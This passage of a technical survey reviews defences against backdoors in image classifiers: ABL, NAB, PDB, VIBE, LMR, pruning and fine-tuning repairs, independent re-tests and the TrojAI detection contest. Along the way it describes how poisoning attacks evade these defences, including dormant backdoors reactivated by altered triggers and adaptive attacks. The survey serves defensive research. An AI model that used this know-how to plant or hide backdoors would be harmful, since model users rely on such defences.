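Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) based *Anti-Backdoor Learning* on the observation that a network learns poisoned images faster than clean ones. A trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a class such as cats. The team trained a network on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 10%, and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on the poisoned images fell faster in all nine attacks, and in six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

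Throwing out the low-loss images early in training is not enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. Later on, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore widens the gap first. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it replaces the usual loss $\ell$ on each image with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell,\qquad\gamma=0.5.$$

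Training proceeds as usual while the loss is above 0.5, but once it falls below that, the gradient's sign is reversed and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, for the labelled class, so the network never becomes very confident about ordinary images. Poisoned images still tend to fall below 0.5 because their loss drops so quickly.

ABL then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss and spends the remaining passes minimising

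$$\mathbb E_{\text{rest}}[\ell]-\mathbb E_{\text{isolated}}[\ell].$$

The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the isolated images' labels. If CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, ABL isolates at most 500 of them, and the other 4,500 continue to reinforce the backdoor. But because both terms are averages, each isolated image counts 99 times as much as any other image. All the poisoned images also share one target class, so breaking the link between trigger and target in some of them weakens it in the rest.

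ABL needs no clean images. Its inventors report these averages:

| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success rate before / after | Clean accuracy before / after | Clean accuracy on unpoisoned data, without / with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.73% / 7.69% | 83.55% / 84.76% | 89.12% / 88.41% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 99.38% / 7.27% | 96.80% / 95.25% | 97.87% / 96.41% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.63% / 6.00% | 85.53% / 86.87% | 89.93% / 88.31% |

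The last column shows that ABL lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points when none of the training images are poisoned. ABL always isolates and unlearns 1% of the images, even if they are all clean.

Unlearning worked better than deletion in these tests. When Li, Koren and colleagues deleted the 20% of images that looked most suspicious and retrained from scratch, BadNets still succeeded 11.21% of the time, compared with 3.04% after ABL. ABL was less effective against blended triggers, which still succeeded 16.23% of the time on CIFAR-10. With half of the training set poisoned, ABL still reduced the success rates of four attacks to between 4.98% and 27.28%. At 70%, it still stopped BadNets, but the blended attack succeeded 62.28% of the time. Li, Koren and colleagues point out that nobody should train on such a dataset anyway.

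*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that Barni and colleagues' sinusoidal wave attack had a success rate of 97.61% after ABL, higher than the 90.90% without any defence. Clean accuracy fell from 77.53% to 59.30%. In an earlier CIFAR-10 test by ABL's inventors, ABL had reduced the same attack's success rate to 0.09%. One possible explanation for the later result is that the wave images did not have the lowest loss, so ABL unlearned clean images and left the backdoor in place.

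The 2026 paper's own defence also assumes that networks learn poisoned images early, and uses an extra branch of the network to absorb them. An adaptive attack that suppressed this early learning reduced the attack success rate in the extra branch to 55.59%, while the rate in the main branch stayed at 99.84%. These figures describe the two branches, not the complete defence, but they suggest that an attacker can reduce the difference in learning speed between poisoned and clean images.

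### Planting a backdoor for the defender

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, an ICCV paper, left the attacker's backdoor in the network and added another to counteract it. Their method, NAB, first flags 5% of the training images as suspect, for example with ABL's isolation step. It then guesses the true label $r(x)$ of each suspect image. If the guess differs from the given label $y$, NAB puts a black $2\times2$ patch, the "stamp", in the top-left corner and changes the label:

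$$(x,y)\mapsto\begin{cases}(S(x),\,r(x)) & \text{if } r(x)\neq y,\\ (x,\,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training then proceeds normally. Because most of the stamped images also contain the attacker's trigger, the network learns not to associate the stamp and trigger together with the target class. Once the network is deployed, the defender stamps every incoming image, which has little effect on clean images but suppresses the backdoor in triggered ones.

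Liu and colleagues compared NAB with neural attention distillation (NAD), which repairs a trained model, and with a version of ABL to which they added a fine-tuning stage. The average results cover five attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on Tiny ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy / attack success rate | Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy / attack success rate | Triggered CIFAR-10 images classified correctly |
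|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02% / 99.45% | 64.42% / 99.61% | – |
| NAD | 89.00% / 3.90% | 60.67% / 4.25% | 82.45% |
| ABL | 90.04% / 2.67% | 58.18% / 0.23% | 86.86% |
| NAB | 92.44% / 0.52% | 62.81% / 0.87% | 72.95% |

NAB lost the least clean accuracy, about 1.6 points on each dataset, but it classified fewer triggered images correctly than the other defences. The network had learned from guessed labels, many of which were wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest classifying each image with and without the stamp and rejecting it if the two predictions differ. This method rejected 94.37% of triggered images and 3.39% of clean ones. In the earlier example of a million incoming images, it would reject almost 34,000 clean images.

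In the main tests, the label guesser learned from a set of verified images 5% the size of the training set. Another version needs no verified images because it groups images by features that a network learned without labels. It did slightly better than the first in a smaller test of four attacks, with 94.35% clean accuracy and a 0.56% attack success rate.

The defender also has to choose how many images to flag without knowing the poisoning rate. When 10% of the data was poisoned and only 1% was flagged, BadNets still succeeded 61.96% of the time. When 1% was poisoned and 10% was flagged, the defence worked, but clean accuracy fell from 94.55% to 91.23%.

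NAB leaves an image unstamped when its guess matches the image's existing label. In clean-label attacks, the poisoned images already have correct labels, so NAB can counteract these attacks only when some of its guesses are wrong.

PDB, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, defends a network without having to find suspect images. The defender chooses a second trigger and trains the network to change the label in a reversible way when that trigger is present, for example by moving each class to the next one. In use, the defender adds this trigger to every image and reverses the change, so an output of class 4 should mean class 3. The trigger can be large and obvious, since the defender has no reason to hide it. If an image also contains the attacker's trigger, the defensive trigger should override it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) classes PDB and ABL as proactive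 defences, which gain their advantage by assuming a more powerful defender.

Neither NAB nor PDB removes the attacker's backdoor. In Liu and colleagues' plots of the network's features, triggered images without the defender's stamp still form a separate group. Anyone who copies such a model and runs it without the stamp therefore has a backdoored classifier.

### A trap class and hidden labels

*Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, ICCV 2025) introduces ESTI, a method that uses several deliberately backdoored models and a benign one to split a dataset into clean and poisoned parts. Yu, Qi and colleagues argue that earlier defences wrongly treat poisoned images as outliers, since a network may represent some of them much like ordinary members of their class. ESTI relabels the poisoned part as an extra "trap" class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier would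 have eleven classes instead of ten. The trained model should then classify images containing the trigger as "trap" rather than as the attacker's target class.

From this answer, the user learns that an image is suspicious but not what it shows. Mistakes in the split also affect the trained model, because each clean image wrongly placed in the poisoned part teaches the model to send similar clean images to the trap. Yu and colleagues report that ESTI stopped a range of attacks on three datasets and five architectures while maintaining performance on clean images.

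A backdoored model can help split a dataset because it can recognise poisoned images that a clean model would miss. A network that has learned the trigger but little else predicts the labels of poisoned images well and those of clean images badly. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses such a network in its method, HARVEY. After a short initial training run, HARVEY keeps the half of the dataset that is easiest for the network, trains the network further on that half, and refines the split over several rounds. It needs no clean images, but like ABL it assumes that poisoned images are easier to learn. Confusion training, an older method, produces a similar network by mixing in clean images with random labels, which break the link between objects and their labels but not the link between the trigger and the target class.

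A split forces the defender to decide which images to trust. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, also at ICCV, instead treat every given label as unreliable evidence of a true label that nobody has observed. In general terms, the probability of the given label $\tilde y$ is a sum over the possible true labels $y$:

$$p(\tilde y\mid x)=\sum_y p(\tilde y\mid y,x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

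Their method, VIBE, alternates between estimating the true labels and training the classifier on those estimates. It makes the estimates with entropy-regularised optimal transport, which in its usual form solves

$$\max_Q\;\sum_{i,y}Q_{iy}\log p_{iy}+\eta H(Q)\quad\text{with fixed row and column sums.}$$

Here $Q_{iy}$ is the weight with which image $i$ is assigned to class $y$, $p_{iy}$ is the model's current probability for that assignment, and the entropy term $H(Q)$ discourages assignments from becoming certain too early. The row sums give every image the same total weight, while the column sums limit the size of each class. Suppose 5,500 CIFAR-10 images are labeled "airplane", 500 of them falsely, and the column sums allow only 5,000 airplanes. Weight equivalent to at least 500 images then has to move to other classes, and it moves most easily from images for which the model gives another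 class a fairly high probability.

Sabolić and colleagues report that VIBE outperformed earlier defences in every test, including one with 1,000 classes and another with several attacks in the same dataset. Recovering the true label corrects a dirty-label image. In a clean-label attack, the given label is already true, so recovering it doesn't break the link between the trigger and the label, and VIBE needs another way to stop the network from learning the trigger. VIBE can be combined with features learned without labels, which may help.

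### Repairing a model with clean images

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the finished model a little more on clean images. It often leaves the backdoor almost intact, because clean images do not contain the trigger, and once the model classifies them correctly, the loss changes its weights very little. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) shows this in a deliberately difficult test with a low learning rate and few clean images. Fine-tuning reduced BadNets' success rate only from 98.92% to 92.70%.

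NAD gives the model something more specific to learn. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model to serve as a teacher. The original model then trains on the same clean images while matching the teacher's attention maps, which record the parts of an image that most excite each layer. This should weaken its response to the trigger. Three papers with competing defences tested NAD on CIFAR-10:

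| Experiments | Attacks | Clean images, relative to the training set | Attack success rate before / after | Clean accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL paper | 10 | 5% | 97.73% / 20.40% | 83.55% / 80.37% |
| NAB paper | 5 | 5% | 99.45% / 3.90% | 94.02% / 89.00% |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion paper | 9 | About 1% | 96.80% / 23.15% | 95.55% / 89.77% |

In the last row, much of the remaining success comes from DFST, an attack that changes the style of the whole image. It still worked 91.73% of the time after NAD, while the other eight attacks averaged 14.6%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that NAD reduced the success rates of three attacks to below 0.5% but also lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 12 points. A single published figure for a repair method is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with other attacks and settings.

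Two later ICCV methods try to move the model further from its starting point. FT-SAM (2023) fine-tunes on clean images with sharpness-aware minimisation, which the training-set detector from ICLR 2026 applies to poisoned data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L_{\text{clean}}(\theta+\varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the small change in the weights that increases the loss most. FT-SAM is based on the observation that neurons linked to the backdoor often have large weights, which ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes. It allows larger perturbations where the weights are larger, so the weights of those neurons shrink.

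D3, from 2025, rewards distance from the original weights $\theta_0$ directly. In simplified form, it solves

$$\max_\theta\;d(\theta,\theta_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\le\tau.$$

One study found that ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave a model's weights in a region where the loss is low on both clean and triggered images, so the backdoor keeps working. Moving the weights farther from their original values should help the model escape this region, but does not guarantee it. Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, for example if they contain the same neurons in a different order.

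UNIT (ECCV 2024) limits each neuron's output. It uses a small set of clean images to estimate a normal upper limit $b_k$ for neuron $k$ and replaces the neuron's output $a_k$ with $\min(a_k,b_k)$. If clean images rarely push a neuron above 4 and a trigger pushes it to 9, the next layer receives 4. This should work well against triggers that cause extreme outputs, but less well against triggers that keep outputs within the normal range.

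*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), another ICCV paper, looks at how whole classes move in feature space. A prototype is the average of the features of one class, and the repair penalises movement towards the target class. One version first recovers a trigger by inversion, adds it to clean images and measures the shift

$$V_c=P'_c-P_c,$$

where $P_c$ and $P'_c$ are the prototypes of class $c$ without and with the recovered trigger. This lowered the success rates of WaNet and the Trojan Attack further than the standard version did, but it worked poorly when the trigger was a meaningful object or feature. Trigger inversion has difficulty reproducing such triggers, so the repair inherits the weakness of the detector it relies on. A third version treats every class in turn as the possible target, which avoids having to identify the target first.

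### Pruning without any images

Channel-Lipschitz pruning, presented at ECCV in 2022, needs only the model's weights. A channel is the output of one filter in a layer, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the prediction, so the method looks for channels that magnify changes unusually strongly. It estimates an upper bound for channel $k$ as

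$$\sigma_k=\frac{|\gamma_k|}{s_k}\,\lVert W_k\rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert W_k\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of the filter's weights, arranged as a matrix, and $\gamma_k/s_k$ is the rescaling that the network applies afterwards. The method switches off a channel if

$$\sigma_k>\bar\sigma+u\,d,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ and $d$ are the average and standard deviation of the bounds in that layer. A common setting for $u$ is 3. With an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the method removes every channel above 1.6.

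This rule works best when few channels carry the backdoor, because they raise both the average and the standard deviation. Suppose a share $p$ of the channels in a layer have the same high bound and all the others have the same low one. The high channels then lie

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the average, however large the gap between the two values. For 1% of the channels this is about 10, well above the threshold, but for 10% it is exactly 3. In this simplified layer, the method would therefore miss a backdoor spread evenly over a tenth or more of the channels.

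Clean and Compact (ECCV 2024) also works without images. It breaks the model's weight matrices into simpler components, some of which are more sensitive to triggers than others, and removes components to make the model cleaner and smaller. These two methods suit a user who has downloaded a model but has no trusted data. Without clean images, though, the user cannot check how much the repair has reduced accuracy.

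### Whether the backdoor is gone

In all of these experiments, a repair counts as successful if the original trigger stops working. This test does not show whether the repair removed the backdoor or only the model's response to that trigger.

A re-activation study at NeurIPS in 2024 found that many repaired models still contained the backdoor, often in a dormant form. It compared the models' internal responses with those of the original backdoored model and of a clean one. Slightly altered versions of the original trigger reactivated the backdoor, even when the attacker could only query the repaired model, so keeping the weights secret does not fully prevent the attack.

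Research on flatness-aware backdoors, presented at ECCV in the same year, showed that an attacker who controls training can make a backdoor much harder to remove by fine-tuning. The attacker leaves the model in a flat region of the loss, where moderate changes to the weights hardly affect the backdoor. This directly weakens repairs that make small adjustments, but may be less of a problem for methods such as D3 that move the weights further from their starting values.

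Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for triggers that do not resemble the original one. They argue that a backdoor creates a region in feature space that many different image changes can reach. To locate this region, they measured the average shift in features that the original trigger causes. Moving the features of clean CIFAR-10 images in the direction of this shift raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% at six-tenths of the full shift, and to almost 100% at the full shift.

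They then searched for image changes that produce a similar shift, and repeated the search after repairing the models. One of the repairs was BAN, which fine-tunes a model on clean images while disturbing its neurons. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Original attack | After NAD, original trigger / alternative triggers | After BAN, original trigger / alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92% / 63.38% | 11.73% / 80.88% |
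| Blended | 7.86% / 79.11% | 9.44% / 87.48% |
| WaNet | 10.37% / 68.06% | 8.58% / 81.96% |
| Input-Aware | 10.43% / 85.02% | 21.13% / 74.22% |

Input-Aware is an attack with sample-specific triggers. The paper's introduction claims success rates above 90% after defences, but no result for NAD or BAN reaches that level. NAD also had unusually good conditions, since its teacher was a clean model trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset. A defender with such a model would have no reason to repair the backdoored one.

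It is less clear that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues use access to the model to compute a separate change for each image, as an attacker does when making adversarial examples. An ordinary adversarial attack towards the target class, with no information about the backdoor, succeeded on 98.18% of images for the unrepaired BadNets model when it could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. It also produced shifts similar to those of the guided search. The experiments showed that clean models ignore the original trigger, but did not run the guided search on them. Networks without special protection are usually vulnerable to changes of this size, so much of the alternative triggers' success may not depend on a backdoor.

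The backdoored models also rarely chose the target class when an adversarial attack tried only to cause any mistake. In the WaNet test, they did so for 1.03% of images. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor region persists but is far from most images. They acknowledge that the strongest evidence that the region is a stable weakness would be a single alternative trigger that works on many images and models. For now, the re-activation study gives better reason to doubt repairs because it starts from the trigger the attacker planted.

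### Logit-Margin Repulsion

Yang and colleagues' Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) works with the logits, a network's raw class scores, and aims to make it harder to push an image into the target class by any means. To find the target class, LMR trains a copy of the model to do badly on clean images. Normal recognition collapses first, while the backdoor is largely unaffected, so LMR takes the class that keeps the highest average log-probability as the likely target. Yang and colleagues report that this method identified the right class every time.

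LMR then trains the model on clean images from the other classes with a penalty,

$$\Big(z_c-\max_{j\neq c}z_j+m_1\Big)_+,\qquad m_1=3,$$

where $z_c$ is the score of the suspect class and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. For a cat picture with scores of 6 for "cat" and 4.5 for a suspect class "airplane", the penalty is $4.5-6+3=1.5$. It disappears when the airplane score falls to 3. The best other class is then at least $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the suspect class. A further term keeps the remaining classes apart.

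The training temporarily sacrifices accuracy on the suspect class. To restore it without restoring the backdoor, LMR first cuts the inputs to the last layer whose weights for that class changed most, and then fine-tunes the model on all the clean images. Yang and colleagues compared it with other repairs against nine conventional attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Repair | Method | Clean accuracy | Average attack success rate | Highest attack success rate |
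|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.55% | 96.80% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | Removes channels that clean images hardly use, then fine-tunes | 89.26% | 24.64% | 100% |
| NAD | Matches a teacher's attention maps | 89.77% | 23.15% | 91.73% |
| I-BAU | Trains against a universal perturbation | 90.16% | 15.94% | 38.66% |
| RNP | Unlearns and recovers the clean task to expose backdoor neurons | 93.00% | 13.56% | 99.86% |
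| MNP | Prunes neurons according to the size of their weights | 93.21% | 3.42% | 20.24% |
| LMR | Enlarges the margin, then prunes the last layer | 95.03% | 0.53% | 1.12% |

LMR had the lowest average attack success rate and lost only about half a percentage point of clean accuracy. The paper describes the size of its clean set inconsistently, as both about 1% of the training set (500 CIFAR-10 images) and 1% of the test set (100 images). In a separate test, ten images were enough to reduce the success rates of BadNets and LIRA to about 0.5%, though using more images preserved more accuracy.

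On ImageNet, the average attack success rate fell from 94.18% to 0.68%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.50% to 82.26%. All the percentages fit a test set of 1,200 images with 1,100 outside the target class. This suggests that the experiment used 12 classes, not the full 1,000.

The margin accounts for much of the effect. In the difficult test, fine-tuning alone left BadNets with a success rate of 92.70%. Adding the penalty with a margin of 1 reduced the rate to 69.57%, and a margin of 10 reduced it to 4.84%. Adding the further term as well brought it to 0.69%. LMR also worked on backdoors that stay inactive until the user compresses the model. It reduced the success rate from 99.73% to 0.47% for a backdoor activated by storing the weights at lower precision, and from 99.99% to 1.54% for one activated by pruning.

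LMR partly addresses the evidence about dormant backdoors. It does more than break the link to one known trigger, and its pruning step is meant to stop the backdoor from returning during later fine-tuning. But the main experiments use the attackers' original triggers, not the altered ones from the re-activation study or the alternative triggers of Abad and colleagues. A margin of 3 on clean images also does not limit how far a new trigger can move the scores, so one that raises the target score by 10 relative to the others could still succeed. The pruning affects only the last layer, so earlier layers may still respond to the trigger.

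## Independent re-tests and blind contests

The inventors of a defence choose the attacks, the datasets, the rival methods and the settings for all of them, so they can get flattering results even when acting in good faith. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance alone moves each measured result by about one percentage point (one standard deviation). A team that tries ten settings of its own method and one of its rival's will find its best setting ahead by about 1.5 points on average. Published results often differ by much more, as in the three conflicting tests of neural attention distillation (NAD) on CIFAR-10.

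Independent re-tests and blind contests take these choices out of the inventors' hands.

### A shared test bed

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because differing settings and the difficulty of reproducing others' work had led to unfair comparisons and sometimes false conclusions. In the NAD tests, for example, the undefended models' average clean accuracy differed by 12 points between two of the papers, so the repairs did not start from comparable models. A shared platform avoids this by running every defence on the same backdoored networks.

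The July 2024 version of BackdoorBench implements 20 attacks and 32 defences. It reports 11,492 evaluations of a defence against an attack, using five poisoning rates, four network architectures and four datasets. Testing every combination would take 20 × 32 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 51,200 runs, so the published results cover about 22% of them. Two defences' average results are comparable only if both were tested against the same attacks in the same settings.

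The platform also publishes a leaderboard and its trained models, which make new methods easier to test but also let inventors tune a method to known models. DISTIL's inventors used the platform's standard attacks but ran the comparison themselves.

### What 183 papers on defences tested

Abad and colleagues, in their November 2025 review of 183 papers on defences, recorded how each method had been evaluated:

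| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tests on the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes | About 20% |
| Tests against an adaptive attack | 58% |
| Reports run time | About 5% |
| Reports how stealthy the attacks are | 9 of 183 papers |
| Provides source code | About 80% |

According to the review's conclusion, 73% of defences were tested "only" on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the main text omits "only". The claim is more plausible without that word, since most papers used three datasets.

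Adaptive attacks were more common in papers from security conferences (67%) than in those from AI conferences (55%). The review's introduction says defences are "almost never" tested this way, but its own count contradicts this. The 58% figure does not measure how hard those tests were. A defence's inventors usually design the adaptive attack against it themselves, and they have little reason to make it as strong as possible.

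Most of the other attacks were old. BadNets and blended triggers were the most common, and the newest of the five most popular was SIG, Barni and colleagues' sinusoidal wave attack. (The review dates it to 2021, but the paper appeared in 2019.) The newest of the five defences that papers most often used for comparison was Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), from 2021. A new method can therefore outperform all the usual comparison methods without being tested against a recent one.

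The review leaves out ICCV and ECCV, so only 18 of its papers come from a vision conference, CVPR. It also counts defences for text and other kinds of data, so its percentages do not describe image classifiers alone.

### The same defences on a larger dataset

Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. They used three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also tested each defence without poisoning. The five attacks were BadNets, a blended trigger, WaNet, AdvDoor (which uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger) and the clean-label attack Narcissus. The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others, perhaps because one of the 15 rows in its list contains two methods.

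These are some of the averages at a 5% poisoning rate. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network, then replaces that part.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy / attack success rate | ImageNet, clean accuracy / attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | 62.2% / 22.0% | No result |
| NAD | 61.8% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% / 17.9% | 14.4% / 11.0% |
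| I-BAU | 38.6% / 25.9% | 1.7% / 4.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 55.0% / 79.6% | 15.5% / 97.7% |
| SCALE-UP | 61.2% / 78.0% | 19.0% / 87.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.2% / 47.5% | 71.1% / 0.5% |

Only Meta-Sift, which searches the training set for images that are almost certainly clean, worked on ImageNet. With it, the model's clean accuracy stayed at about 71% at every poisoning rate, roughly the same as without a defence, and the attack success rate never averaged more than 1.4%. PDB, which did well on the smaller datasets, did not finish within ten hours. Every other method either left the backdoor working or greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

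Meta-Sift's ImageNet result covers only BadNets, the blended trigger and WaNet. AdvDoor and Narcissus had success rates below 2% on ImageNet even without a defence, so they could not test one. Narcissus did poorly because of the class-size limit on clean-label attacks. Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet is therefore evidence only about attacks that use false labels.

Meta-Sift also did badly on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy was between 9% and 13%. It's odd for a method to succeed with 1,000 classes and fail with 100, and the settings may be the cause. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout, which they acknowledge probably made several methods look worse than they are. A user with a new dataset faces the same problem, since most of the original papers don't explain how to choose settings for one. The experiments therefore measure how well each defence works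 with its default settings, which may be well below its best performance.

NAD's ImageNet result looks like a technical failure. Its accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a network gets by assigning every image to the same one of 1,000 classes. The attack success rate of such a network is 100% if that class is the target and 0% otherwise, so an average of 50% suggests that about half of the networks assigned every image to the target class. The average was also 50% when none of the training images were poisoned, so the backdoor cannot be the cause. If the class were random, it would be the target only about once in 1,000 times, so a fault in the training or the software is more likely. The result shows that NAD failed as supplied, but it is weak evidence about whether the idea behind the method could work on ImageNet.

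Averages over several attacks can also mislead. On CIFAR-100, PDB left an average attack success rate of 34.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% but only 20.7% at 20%, probably because the mix of attacks changed. A CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the dataset, so Narcissus can contribute to the averages at 0.5% and 1% but not at 5% or 20%. PDB and NAD reduced the success rates of simpler triggers to 1% or less, but Narcissus was much harder to stop. Trap and Replace offered one of the better compromises against Narcissus, with a success rate of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

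Three further findings concern matters that the original papers often leave out:

- Some defences do considerable damage when there is no attack. Undefended CIFAR-100 models trained on clean data had an average accuracy of about 80%. After I-BAU it was 39.6%, and after Meta-Sift 12.6%.
- A single run is not enough. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, and the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was mostly stable.
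- Architecture matters. Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate to about 7% on one convolutional network but only to about 51% on the vision transformer.

In its original paper, ABL stopped most attacks on an ImageNet subset without losing clean accuracy. In the re-test on the full ImageNet, its accuracy was 69.7% without poison but 0.2% or less at every poisoning rate. The original spectral signatures paper reported removing nearly all the poison in its main CIFAR-10 tests, but the re-test on CIFAR-100 found an attack success rate of 79.6%. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that the method was unreliable even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. The re-tests show that the original results don't carry over to these new settings, but because the datasets and triggers differ, they don't show that the original measurements were wrong.

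Neural Cleanse came closer to its original results when Abad and colleagues tested it and two other detectors on poisoned models in groups of ten. The detectors generally recognised successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. That fits Neural Cleanse's original success with small patches. The test used only poisoned models, so it could not measure the false positive rate.

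### Data-free detectors on pre-trained models

Detectors that need no clean images appeal to people who download models, but their inventors rarely test them on pre-trained models, which are trained on one dataset before being adapted to a task. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), published at USENIX Security in August, tested such detectors on more than 30,000 models with common backdoor attacks. The existing methods failed on most of the pre-trained models. The researchers improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained.

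They then studied convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation settles on its answer. They used it to trace the cause of the remaining weaknesses and to build a detector of their own. The shortcut in Neural Cleanse, which judges most classes by the first few steps of the search, may rely on something similar. Speed could be useful because it adds information about how the search went, beyond its final result.

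The new detector outperformed the existing ones in the study, but the researchers were testing their own method, so the result needs an independent check, as any inventor's claim does. The failures of the older methods are stronger evidence, and they are a reason for caution about all data-free scanners. For example, HTell and DFBScanner had high detection rates in their inventors' tests, but those tests do not establish how the scanners would perform on pre-trained models in general.

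### TrojAI: detectors that never see the test models

The US intelligence research agency IARPA started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models. NIST and other partners produced 19,264 models for it, about half of them with backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contest worked and what the organisers learned.

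For each round, the organisers released a set of labelled models for teams to develop their detectors on. They kept two other sets secret: a test set for the leaderboard and a holdout set to check whether teams had adapted their detectors to the test set. Teams never received these hidden models. They submitted their software, and NIST ran it on machines isolated from the internet. The first image-classification round, in June 2020, had 1,000 released models and 200 hidden ones. By September 2022 there were 288 released models and 432 hidden ones, because the organisers wanted detectors that could work with fewer examples.

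Most of the early models classified artificial traffic signs placed in front of street photographs, and the usual trigger was a coloured polygon. Some triggers affected only one source class, and others worked only in a certain position or colour. For single-class triggers, the organisers also put the polygon on signs from other classes and kept their correct labels, so the network could not react to the polygon alone. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole image, like a sepia filter, and left no small patch for a detector to find. A model could contain up to four triggers.

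False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. Some detectors were triggered by ordinary classification errors, and others by adversarial examples that worked on clean models. The organisers therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. This helped the contest test backdoor detection specifically, but also made it easier than checking ordinary downloaded models, which may be both inaccurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples. Clean models can also have what Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", shortcuts that a network learns from its training data without any attacker's involvement, but which an attacker could still exploit.

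At first, the organisers scored detectors by cross-entropy. If $y_n$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and $p_n$ is the detector's estimated probability of a backdoor, the average over $N$ models is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[y_n\log p_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\big].$$

Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69. The score penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that judges 95 of 100 models correctly scores 0.35 if it always reports 99.9% confidence, but 0.20 if it always reports 95%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, although this did not change which models their detectors flagged. The programme later switched to the AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

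To see how well detectors transferred, the organisers ran the submissions from rounds 2, 3 and 4 (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three rounds. The results for three teams were:

| Team | Detectors from round 2 | Detectors from round 3 | Detectors from round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good on round 2, slight transfer to round 3, poor on round 4 | Good on round 3, several also good on round 2, none good on round 4 | Good on round 4, some also good on round 2 and fair on round 3 |
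| TrinitySRITrojAI | Good on round 2, slight transfer to rounds 3 and 4 | Fairly good on round 3, slight transfer to rounds 2 and 4 | Good on round 4, poor on rounds 2 and 3 |
| ARM-UCSD | – | Good on round 3, poor on rounds 2 and 4 | – |

Reese and colleagues see the first team's progress as a success for the programme because its detectors worked on more rounds over time. However, its round 4 detectors did well on an older round whose training models had been public for months. Transfer to a later round is the harder test, and none of the three teams' detectors did well on it. A user checking a model for an attack that nobody has seen before is in the same position as a team testing its round 3 detector on round 4.

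The hidden sets also revealed overfitting within a round. After a poor first attempt in round 4, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submitted three detectors that did very well on the released models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next detector did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the organisers' threshold for beating the round. The organisers did not find that teams scored much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently not revealed the test answers.

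Over the whole programme, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. This supports the basic idea of Neural Cleanse, though not its original form. Weight analysis was much faster and worked best on small models when the detector had reference models for comparison. On large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor in the weights became too faint to detect statistically, which could also be one reason data-free detectors struggle with pre-trained models.

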